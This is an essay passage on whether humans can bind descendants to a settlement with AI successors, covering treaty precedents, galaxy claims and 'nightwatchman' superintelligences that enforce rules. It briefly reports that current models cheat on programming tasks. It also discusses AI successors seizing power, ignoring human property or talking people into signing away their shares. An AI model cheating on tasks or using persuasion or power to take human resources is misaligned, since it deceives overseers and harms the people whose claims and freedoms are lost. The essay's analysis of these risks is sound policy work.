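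To work out how long a commitment could last, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he looked for the point at which most of the adults who had made a decision would be dead. Using a table of 23,994 deaths from the French naturalist Buffon, he calculated that a society with that many births a year would always contain 348,417 people over 21, half of whom would die within 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this to 19 years and concluded that every public debt, law and constitution lapses after that time. Enforcing one for longer, he wrote, would be "an act of force and not of right."

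Jefferson applied the same reasoning to territory. He imagined that earlier French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled all the rent in France. The living French would not have to hand over their country, because their right to the soil came from nature and not from their predecessors. On this view, AI successors who accepted the galaxies from one generation of humans would be like honest buyers of "what the seller had no right to convey."

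Jefferson's 19-year figure depends on how long people live, which is a problem if successors cure ageing. If each person had a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, half the signers would still be alive after almost 1,400 years, and his rule would let them bind everyone born in the meantime. A fairer rule would count the newcomers. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, people born since the signing would outnumber the signers within about 70 years, however long the signers lived.

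### Inherited benefits and silent consent

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison answered that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. If they also use what the dead built, they owe something in return, which they can give only by respecting the builders' wishes. He added that a generation may borrow for purposes that help its descendants, such as repelling a conquest. He thought the burdens people inherit should not exceed what their predecessors did for them, but admitted that few national debts would pass this test.

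Madison had practical objections too. If all laws expired on a known date, most property rights would expire with them. People would fight over what came next, property would lose value as the date approached, and people would have little reason to start work they couldn't finish before the date. He preferred to say that people who don't repeal a law have silently accepted it. Without an idea like this, he thought, even majority rule would need the explicit agreement of every person who came of age.

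Jefferson had anticipated the point about repeal, arguing that factions, bribery and unequal representation often prevent a majority from repealing a law it dislikes, so a law that expires is easier to control. Madison's argument is probably stronger for ordinary laws, since few countries would want to re-enact their whole legal system every 19 years. But silence counts as acceptance only if people could have objected, so the silence of descendants who could never change a settlement would not count as accepting it.

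Madison's test about benefits and burdens is more useful to a defender of the static reserve. Suppose successors offered a cure for ageing in exchange for a permanent limit on the human share. Later generations would also enjoy the cure, but if humans would have found it themselves a century later, the bargain would mostly benefit people alive during that century, while the limit would burden everyone born afterwards. The signers also could not claim to have improved the distant galaxies, which are still in their natural state.

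### What each generation must save

The American philosopher John Rawls's just savings principle is an influential account of what generations owe one another. *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* (Picchio, 2024) divides it into two stages. Until a society has secure and just institutions, each generation must save something for the next, at a rate that rises as the society gets richer. After that, people only have to maintain what they have, and later generations are not entitled to a higher material standard of living.

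Rawls's principle covers how much a generation must do for its descendants, not what it may forbid them to do. A static reserve with fair courts and good schools might therefore satisfy the principle, but that wouldn't show that people now may bind their descendants to it. Rawls allowed a society to stop growing partly because people should be free to decide how hard to work, and their children need the same freedom, even if they decide differently.

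Rawls's method also counts against a permanent freeze. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains, he asks people who don't know which generation they belong to to choose a savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Hardly anyone today would want the people of 1800 to have frozen living standards permanently at the level of their time, when about four in ten children died before the age of five.

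Picchio argues that people choosing in this way would go further and require continual economic growth, a conclusion Rawls wanted to avoid. Picchio assumes that they would pick the principle with the best possible outcome instead of guarding against the worst. That is a risky way to choose, and physical limits would eventually make the requirement impossible to meet. But people can object to ancestors who ban improvement without accepting Picchio's principle.

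### People who owe their existence to the settlement

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a puzzle, now called the non-identity problem, about whether we can harm distant descendants at all. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so almost any large change in how people live will change who is born. For example, the European Commission has found that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births, most of which probably would not have happened otherwise.

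The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes Parfit's case of a community that uses up its natural resources. Life is slightly better for about two centuries and much worse after that. The people who live later would never have existed if the community had conserved its resources, because different couples would have met and had children at different times. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that the policy made any of them worse off. The same would be true of a static reserve, because after a few generations nearly everyone in it would not have existed without the agreement that confined them.

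Some philosophers reply that we can harm people without making them worse off than they would have been. On this view, we harm people if we bring them into existence below a level of well-being they are entitled to. A miserable reserve would therefore harm the people born into it, but a comfortable one would not, unless the level included some freedom to develop.

Others appeal to rights. James Woodward discusses an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race. The plane crashes and everyone aboard dies. The agent saved Smith's life but still wronged Smith. People in a reserve might likewise owe their lives to an agreement that violated their rights. Parfit objected that people who are glad to be alive would waive such a right, much as we assume an unconscious patient would agree to urgent surgery. David Velleman answers that being glad to have been born doesn't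 mean giving up what you were owed at birth.

The non-identity problem applies mainly to signing the settlement, and less to enforcing it later. Suppose a woman born in the reserve tries to leave at 30 and successors turn her back. She already exists and would be the same person if they let her through, so stopping her makes her worse off than she would otherwise be. Even if she would never have been born without the settlement, that can't excuse stopping her. The successors would need some other justification, such as the burden that letting her go would place on them.

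Trusteeship also avoids the problem, because a trustee can have duties before anyone knows who the beneficiaries will be. Someone managing a fund for grandchildren not yet born may invest the money but not spend it on a holiday. The encyclopedia's entry on intergenerational justice describes a related duty not to wilfully destroy valuable things that earlier people left for later ones. Living people owe this duty to their predecessors and to one another, so it doesn't depend on harm to any future person. However, a trustee can protect only what belongs to the trust. Earth and people's freedom to improve themselves seem to qualify, but humanity's claim to galaxies it has never visited is much weaker.

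### When refusal risks extinction

A generation that accepts a static reserve to avoid extinction has a much better excuse than one that accepts it for comfort, because without the bargain there might be no descendants. Similarly, a trustee may sell half an estate to save the other half, and Madison thought descendants should help pay for a war that had saved them from conquest.

But permission to act in an emergency usually ends when the emergency does. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, but may not keep making the patient's decisions after the patient wakes up. Similarly, people facing extinction could accept a small reserve on behalf of their descendants for as long as the danger lasted. To justify a permanent reserve, they would have to show that its permanence made humanity safer.

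The table gives an invented example in which open-ended development is worth 100, even if it starts a century late, and a permanent static reserve is worth 40.

| Choice | Risk of extinction | Value if humanity survives | Average value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse any settlement | 30% | 100 | 70 |
| Accept a reserve for a century | 6% | 100 | 94 |
| Accept a permanent reserve | 5% | 40 | 38 |

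Most of the safety comes from having a settlement at all, and making it permanent loses far more than it gains. The permanent reserve would be the best choice only if both alternatives carried a risk of extinction above 62 percent. This could happen if successors refused to offer a temporary settlement because they feared that humans would one day become dangerous rivals. But successors strong enough to destroy humanity would have little to fear from it, and a generous upper limit on the human share would give them much of the reassurance that a permanent reserve would.

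The source of the danger also matters. Madison was thinking of lenders who had helped fight off a conqueror. If human governments were about to destroy one another and successors could stop them, descendants would owe the successors something for their help. If the successors threatened to kill everyone, they would be in the conqueror's position. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) voids a treaty obtained through an unlawful threat or use of force. People might still be wise to sign under such a threat, but their descendants would have no moral duty to keep the promise.

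### Settlements that people made to last

In 1494 Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which divided the non-Christian world between them along a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. *Don't settle for less than 3 galaxies*, an online essay, compares the treaty with decisions that governments and AI companies might soon make about space. The two countries finished negotiating within 15 months of Columbus's return, without proper maps, and Columbus insisted that he had reached Asia. They meant the treaty to last forever and swore not to ask the Pope to release them from it.

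The 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas drew a line dividing lands outside Europe between Spain and Portugal. Nobody consulted the people who already lived in the Americas. England and France ignored the line, and Portuguese settlers moved far beyond it in Brazil. In 1750 Spain and Portugal agreed to abandon it and draw borders based largely on who occupied what. The 1494 treaty lasted as long as it did partly because neither side could enforce it closely.

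The United States made a different kind of lasting promise in the Fort Laramie treaty of 1868, which guaranteed the Sioux "absolute and undisturbed use" of a large reservation that included the Black Hills of South Dakota. The treaty also protected later generations against a hasty sale by making any transfer of the land invalid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. After prospectors found gold, federal negotiators got signatures from only about a tenth of them, but Congress took the Black Hills anyway in 1877.

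In *United States v. Sioux Nation* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus a century's interest, more than $100 million in total, for the government's taking of the Black Hills. The Sioux have refused the money, now worth more than a billion dollars, because they want the land. A right to reopen a settlement would similarly disappoint human descendants if they could win their case only after AI successors had used up the stars.

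The 1991 environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty is more carefully designed. It bans mining in Antarctica, and the countries with decision-making status can change it at any time if they all agree. From 2048, fifty years after the protocol came into force, any of those countries can call a conference to review it. The ban has no expiry date, and changing it through a conference will still require broad agreement, including ratification by all 26 countries that had decision-making status in 1991. The ban must also stay until binding rules on mining are in force. But if the conference adopts a change that does not take effect within three years, a country can begin to withdraw.

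International law also lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis for the state's consent, and the change must radically transform its remaining obligations. Courts apply this rule strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's use of this argument to end a dam treaty made under communism.

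Humans in a reserve could not rely on a similar clause. Article 62 does not apply to treaties that establish a boundary, because reopening borders could start wars, and an agreement creating a static reserve would largely do that. Successors could also argue that everyone had foreseen rapid technological change, and Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee. People who want later generations to be able to reopen a settlement should include that right in its terms.

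### Why advanced AI could make a settlement last

Past settlements have usually weakened because their makers died, outsiders ignored them or a stronger party broke its word. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can, could overcome these problems. Institutions run by such AI might pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years.

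MacAskill summarizes their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power would train an AI to understand a constitution and to aim to enforce it. It would put this AI in charge of the police and army, or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution and stop anyone from making robots that would not. It would store copies of the AI in many places in case someone destroyed one. The working copies might change as they learned, so the original would periodically check whether they still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they had meant.

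Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could inspect the other's AI closely enough to confirm that it was loyal to the treaty. Other technologies could make change even less likely. Rulers who didn't age could stay in power indefinitely. If star systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them.

People might also be able to choose their children's preferences so that each generation is born content with the settlement. Madison's idea of silent consent could not then justify the settlement, because even unanimous approval would show only that choosing those preferences had worked.

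A settlement could also become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a government that is secure for ten years and uses them to secure another twenty, then another forty. Seven such terms would total more than 1,200 years. Successors who agreed to a temporary reserve could also use its term to make themselves harder to challenge, so the agreement would need to prevent that.

This kind of lock-in is not possible yet because it needs AI that reliably keeps the goal people give it, and current training and inspection methods can't guarantee that. Even a perfectly loyal AI would face questions the drafters had never considered, such as whether an edited copy of an uploaded mind counts as human, and its answers could change the settlement's effect even if the text stayed the same.

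Long-lasting enforcement could also protect humans. An incorruptible guardian of the Fort Laramie treaty would have kept the Black Hills under Sioux control. The danger is that the same methods could preserve a limit that later generations have good reason to reject. *Don't settle for less than 3 galaxies* suggests that people could already agree to rule out a few things, including immortal sadistic dictators and a "stagnant monoculture everywhere forever". A permanent ban on killing or enslaving humans would be much easier to defend than a permanent decision about how many stars they may have.

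### Four ways to write the settlement

| Design | If nobody acts | How it can change | Main danger for humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perpetual | It continues | It can't | Mistakes last forever |
| Renewable | It expires | Either side can decline to renew it | They lose their protection |
| Reviewable at set dates | It continues | Both sides must agree | Successors refuse every change |
| Open to reopening by humans alone | It continues | Humans can demand a review, and a neutral panel decides | Successors influence the humans or the panel |

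Only the perpetual design guarantees a static reserve. It lets both sides plan, but it requires the first generation to be right about everything that matters to every later generation.

The renewable design is closest to Jefferson's proposal, and it can work well between parties who need each other. *how to make the future better* gives the example of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary first terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States.

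But expiry could be disastrous in an agreement between humans and far more powerful successors, because the successors would keep their power after it lapsed, while humans might have no legal protection. It would be safer for only the limits on humans to expire. The term should also be measured in calendar time. The same essay suggests that some laws could instead expire after a certain amount of subjective time, measured by computation, but for a mind running a million times faster than a human's, twenty subjective years would pass in less than eleven minutes.

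Scheduled reviews avoid a sudden loss of protection and give each generation a chance to object. But if both sides must approve any change, successors who benefit from the existing terms can refuse, and a review every twenty years could become a formality. Reviews would be more useful if an independent panel could settle disagreements, or if part of the limit relaxed automatically unless both sides voted to keep it.

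Letting only humans reopen the settlement would resemble how many legal systems treat children's contracts, though it may look unfair. A child can often cancel a contract that still binds the adult on the other side. Descendants have a stronger case for release than the child, since they signed nothing. Successors would still need protection against endless demands. The agreement could allow one review per generation, cap the human share in advance and rule out claims to places where successors already live. It would also have to keep some territory empty in the meantime.

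The fairest arrangement would probably combine permanent guarantees for humans with limits that humans could reopen. It would help to add the Fort Laramie treaty's three-quarters rule, this time with reliable enforcement. Leaders under pressure could then accept a temporary limit in an emergency, but they would need the consent of most of the people they represented to give up the right to reopen it.

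## Later human claims to resources beyond Earth

A right to reopen a settlement needs to be paired with a deferred claim to the stars, so that they haven't been used up by the time humans ask for them. Property law has long recognized similar claims. If a man leaves his house to his wife for her lifetime and then to his daughter, the daughter has a property right in it from the day he dies, even if she can't move in for thirty years. In many countries she can go to court if her mother starts demolishing the house. A human claim to the stars would also need a definite owner, a defined region of space, a rule about when people may start using it, and somebody able to stop others from using it up first.

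### What space law leaves for latecomers

Under Article I of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), the exploration and use of outer space is "the province of all mankind", and all countries are free to take part. Under Article II, no country may appropriate any part of outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by occupying it or by any other means.

These rules stop a country from claiming the Moon by planting a flag, but they don't save anything for latecomers. If miners took all the ice from a lunar crater, later arrivals would still have free access to the crater but would find no ice there. Governments disagree about whether such mining is a form of appropriation. O'Brien argues in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?* that no country can have an exclusive right to use any location or resource in space. Countries that sign the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles, take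 the opposite view. Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty* quotes their statement that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The Accords had 60 signatories by January 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* (2026).

Article II would also be an obstacle to a deferred claim, because a government that reserved a thousand stars for its descendants would be breaking the treaty. A claim on behalf of all humanity might be lawful, since the article mentions only *national* appropriation, but nobody has the authority to make one.

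The Moon Agreement (1979) comes closer to a deferred claim. It declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, and its parties promise to set up a system for sharing the benefits once mining is about to become feasible. Countries without rockets would therefore have a right to a share of the benefits before they could reach the Moon themselves. But fewer than 20 countries are parties, and the United States, Russia and China are not. Astralytical reports that Saudi Arabia, which had also signed the Artemis Accords, withdrew from the Moon Agreement in January 2024 without giving a reason. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* records a March 2024 declaration by Colombia that part of the orbit used by communications satellites belongs to Colombia.

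The UN's Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities is trying to agree on principles for space mining. Its *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, prepared by the chair and vice-chair in 2025, separates ideas that most governments seem to share from text that individual governments have proposed. The status of extraction was still in dispute that October, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). A bracketed passage in a draft preamble from UNOOSA, the UN's space office, would make clear that the principles create no binding rights.

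In April 2026, the group's chair said that governments would receive a consolidated draft by early September and hold up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, aiming for consensus by 2027 (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*). Even if they reach consensus, the resulting recommendations will cover mining and will not divide territory.

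### Reserved mines and reserved orbits

The law of the sea has gone further and set aside actual sites. Under a 1982 UN convention, the deep seabed beyond national waters is also the common heritage of mankind, and miners need a contract from the International Seabed Authority. An applicant from a rich country may have to propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into halves of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data for both. The Authority chooses one half to reserve for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would run, and lets the applicant explore the other. Because the Authority chooses, the applicant has a good reason to divide the area fairly.

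The Enterprise has never mined anything, but developing countries have taken up some of these sites. Nauru and Tonga sponsored companies to explore two of them. A Canadian firm, The Metals Company, came to own both companies, so much of any profit would go abroad.

Before joining the convention, rich countries negotiated a 1994 agreement that removed the duty to share mining technology and put a time limit on the reserved sites. Once the Enterprise is operating independently, it has 15 years to apply for a site. After that, the company that gave up the site can apply to mine it if it offers the Enterprise a joint venture. A similar time limit would seriously weaken a human claim to the stars, because successors could keep humans from developing spaceships until the claim lapsed.

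A powerful state outside the system can also ignore it. In April 2025 a subsidiary of The Metals Company asked the United States, which has never joined the convention, for permission to mine the Pacific seabed without the Authority's approval.

Countries have a better-protected claim to positions in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same point on the ground. Satellites too close together can interfere with each other, so good positions are limited. The International Telecommunication Union normally gives priority to whoever applies first, and applicants have seven years to start using a position. Developing countries feared that nothing would be left by the time they could afford satellites, so in 1988 governments adopted a plan that gives every country at least one position, with frequencies to cover its territory, whether or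 not it has a satellite.

Many countries have never used their orbital positions, and an unused position can become less useful. Under an older plan for broadcasting satellites, some countries kept their formal rights, but interference from other countries' systems degraded their positions so badly that in 2019 governments gave them priority in getting new ones. A human claim would also need protection against this kind of loss, for instance if successors took the planets from a reserved star system and left only the star.

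### Tickets to the galaxies

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a plan for dividing up space as a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the team kept this material out of the main text because they worried that policymakers in Washington would find auctions of galaxies too strange.

The plan would give people claims to space that they could later sell. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement calls these claims "tickets" and estimates that the average one would cover a ten-billionth of everything within reach, or about two galaxies by Ord's count. Other options in the supplement are a waiting period before anyone may sell and a schedule that would distribute 10 percent of space now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on.

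Tickets might be cheap at first. Everything people own today is worth very roughly $500 trillion. If the reachable galaxies were together worth as much, each would cost $25,000, and a poor family might reasonably sell two to buy a house. Prices can collapse when millions of people sell at once. If they held up, few people would probably sell, because there might not be enough money on Earth to buy them out. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold them for very little, and within a few years a small number of owners controlled much of the economy.

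The critic who warned that people with less space would die sooner wants to make the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or lease them for a thousand years. There are precedents for this. Most countries ban the sale of organs, and Americans can't sell their right to a state pension. When the US government settled Alaska Native land claims in 1971, it gave people shares in new corporations but barred them from selling those shares for twenty years. Congress later extended the restriction indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it.

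Inalienability also prevents sales that would make both sides better off. Someone who never wants to leave Earth might much prefer a cure for a rare disease to two galaxies. But the case for a ban is stronger when the buyers are successors, who would be far richer and more persuasive than any human seller and could buy the whole human share one ticket at a time. A sensible compromise might let people trade tickets with one another but not with successors.

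The same critic suggests releasing space in shells. People would divide the space within 1,000 light years of the Sun now, and some later competition or civic process would assign each further shell of the same thickness. The next shell alone has seven times the volume of the first sphere, so most of the territory would remain open while people learned from their early mistakes. Another reader objects that people could copy themselves to win the later rounds, and the critic replies that a person's copies could all count as one person.

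Timing is a more serious problem. The reachable universe is about 16.5 million shells deep, so releasing one shell each century would take 1.65 billion years. The farthest galaxies, which cosmic expansion will put out of reach first, would be released last. The 10 percent schedule has a similar problem if each interval is ten times longer than the last, because the ninth release would come after a billion years, when a fifth of the galaxies would already be out of reach. Either plan would need probes to travel out early and hold distant galaxies for owners chosen later.

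A reader of Forethought's watchman essay proposes increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and checking the results before each step. About 13 such steps would take humanity from its present energy use to the Sun's whole output. This seems the most practical of the staged plans, since people could take the first few steps within a lifetime and would find out early whether successors kept their word.

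### A guard on every probe

None of these plans works unless somebody can stop theft across enormous distances. If successors occupied a human star 500 light years away, people on Earth would learn of it 500 years later, and help would take at least another 500 to arrive. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months. By comparison, a message from Earth to the nearest star beyond the Sun takes more than four years.

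In August 2026 Forethought developed the supplement's suggestion that every probe leaving the Solar System should carry a "nightwatchman", an artificial superintelligence limited to enforcing a few rules. The nightwatchman would remain stronger than anyone else in the colony the probe founded. It would inspect large industrial sites and let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it. It would prevent people from seizing others' territory, causing suffering on a vast scale or triggering a disaster that could spread between galaxies. Otherwise the colonists could live as they liked.

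Such a system could protect the stars reserved for humans well. Since all expansion would begin at the Sun, the first watchmen could check every launch, and later ones could guard the reserved region from outside. But the watchmen would have to be extraordinarily reliable. With 4 × 10²⁰ stars within reach, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure at each would lead to 400 billion failures. If the watchmen were identical, they might all share a flaw, and varying their designs would make it more likely that at least one was bad. Forethought would probably oppose the system if nobody could guarantee that the watchmen would enforce only their narrow rules.

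Human claims would also depend on who can change the rules. Forethought suggests that legitimate authorities, perhaps through a universal vote, could send the watchmen new instructions, but leaves open who would vote. By Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁵ minds per star, the successors around a single star would outnumber humanity by about a quadrillion to one. If they could vote, they could eliminate the human share, so changing any rule that protects it should require human consent.

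*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an online essay, proposes a similar guard for the years around the creation of superintelligence, which would, among other things, block premature claims to space. It gives the example of a hypothetical treaty in 1700 that gave England the whole Milky Way outside Earth in exchange for its parts of Canada. Nobody today should honour such a treaty, because the signers could not speak for later people and had no idea what they were giving up. These are also good reasons to reject a sale of humanity's prospects in the first years of AI.

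A reader of the essay points out that the outcome of a negotiation depends on what happens if it fails. On Earth, people could fall back on the property they have now, but no one owns the unclaimed stars. If everyone may take what they can reach by default, AI successors have little reason to agree to anything else. A guard that kept the stars empty until both sides agreed would give humans much more bargaining power.

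### A thousand light years

Suppose humans claimed every star within 1,000 light years of the Sun. At the density of stars near us, that would be about 17 million stars, or somewhat fewer because stars thin out above and below the Milky Way's disc. This is less than 0.02 percent of the galaxy's stars and about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of those in the reachable universe. With a population of eight billion, there would be one star for every 470 people.

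Patient successors would lose almost nothing by leaving the sphere unused. At Ord's rate, cosmic expansion puts a share of the reachable galaxies as large as the sphere out of reach about every two hours, so giving up the sphere forever would be like starting to spread through space two hours late. Leaving it empty for only 10,000 years would waste about as much starlight as 34 stars like the Sun will produce in the rest of their lives.

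The sphere's location is the worst possible for successors starting from the Solar System, however, because they would have to cross it to reach any star they could use. They would need a right of passage, and even near the speed of light, the trip to the nearest usable star would take 1,000 years. If they valued each year 1 percent less than the one before, they would care about little except the nearest stars. The table compares their losses with those of patient successors. It assumes that successors travel at almost the speed of light, all stars are equally useful and stars are spread evenly.

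| Radius of the human claim | Stars | Loss to patient successors | Loss to successors who discount by 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 light years | 460 | 1 part in 10¹⁸ | 0.4% |
| 100 light years | 17,000 | 4 parts in 10¹⁷ | 8% |
| 300 light years | 460,000 | 1 part in 10¹⁵ | 58% |
| 1,000 light years | 17 million | 4 parts in 10¹⁴ | 99.7% |

The last column shows the share of everything beyond the Solar System, valued from today. The same claim would set one kind of successor back two hours and take almost everything from another, so humans would need to know how patient their successors were before deciding what to ask for.

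Impatient successors might still accept a human claim to stars much farther away. They would hardly miss 17 million stars 10,000 light years away, and patient humans might not mind the long journey. But humans would have to depend on the successors' promise for at least 10,000 years before anyone could use the territory, and successors would be settling the space in between.

Nothing physical would stop successors from taking the sphere, but patient ones would have little reason to. If seizing it carried even a one-in-a-trillion chance of starting a war in which they lost everything, the expected loss would be more than twenty times the gain. Rival successors might want the nearby stars for energy and factories to help them race to the rest, so the rule would have to bind all of them equally.

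### Whether property would survive

Counting on such claims may be wishful thinking. Many people who study AI risk doubt that a superintelligence would respect human property. In a passage quoted in *Dos Capital*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares relying on property rights to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

The essay "On Owning Galaxies" argues that property depends on someone powerful enough to enforce it, and that a superintelligence would have more power than any court or army. The Aztecs owned a lot of gold, but the Spanish took it. The essay also argues that even a superintelligence that respected contracts could talk people into signing everything away. If there were many AIs, they might respect one another's property, as countries do, but not that of humans. And an AI that cared about people would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth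 happened to exist when it took over.

Alexander, replying to the essay, agrees that property might not survive and that nobody would get anything from a misaligned AI. But he thinks an aligned AI might be like a good remote worker, who follows the company's published rules, serves users and obeys the law. There may be little time between such AI and superintelligence to adopt a different approach. Governments and companies would then ask obedient AIs how to get through the transition safely, and the new order would develop from the old one, with money and ownership intact. A chief executive who wanted to seize power would have to replace the company's alignment staff and retrain its models over many months without anyone raising the alarm.

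Critics answered that current models already cheat on programming tasks, so it is unclear how well they have absorbed the rules. They also argued that a whole company could serve its own interests as easily as its chief executive could. Alexander's reply persuasively describes one way property might survive. It is less reassuring here because it assumes AIs still answer to human institutions, and a deferred claim has to last after successors hold most of the power.

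Human claims could be more secure if successors came to power by getting rich through trade under human law. Their own holdings would then depend on that law, and voiding human titles would weaken theirs. Some legal scholars think people should encourage such trade by letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, since AIs that humans can shut down at will have a strong reason to attack first.

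Even when property rights survive a change of power, they may not help the owners much. When the United States took California from Mexico in 1848, it promised to respect the property of Mexicans living there. Congress then required landowners to prove their titles. The authorities confirmed about 600 of 813 claims, but the average case took 17 years, and many owners lost their land to lawyers and creditors in the meantime. Humans might similarly win every case against their AI successors but use up the resources they had claimed beyond Earth in paying their legal fees.

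### Making the promise believable

Humans should try to settle the terms and set up the guards while successors still need something from them. During that period, people could help design and test the guards, and check that nobody had given them secret loyalties. Later, they might have to take the successors' word for it. The rule itself should be simple enough to check, such as a ban on building anything inside a stated radius. A duty to leave humans "enough" would give successors too much room for interpretation.

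Having several guarantors might help, depending on what each would gain from a betrayal. The major European powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, and when Germany invaded in 1914, Britain went to war partly to defend it. But between 1772 and 1795, Poland's three powerful neighbours divided the whole country among themselves. Successors who shared a border with the human region would face the same temptation, so it would be better to include some guarantors too far away to profit from a partition.

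Humans would also be safer if they had some power. In a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one participant suggests that a superintelligence on Earth might defeat a less intelligent rival that controlled a vast swarm of solar collectors. If so, owning stars would do little to protect humans unless they also had AI advisers and guards that were loyal to them and as capable as the successors. A few human outposts in the reserved region would also help, because the successors could not then treat it as abandoned.

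Successors could show good faith by handing over some resources early. They might give humans control of a fixed part of the Sun's output within ten years, open the nearest star systems to them within a century and let human inspectors watch every launch in the meantime. If the successors missed the first deadline, people would learn that the promise couldn't be trusted while they might still be able to respond, a warning they wouldn't get if nothing were due for 10,000 years.
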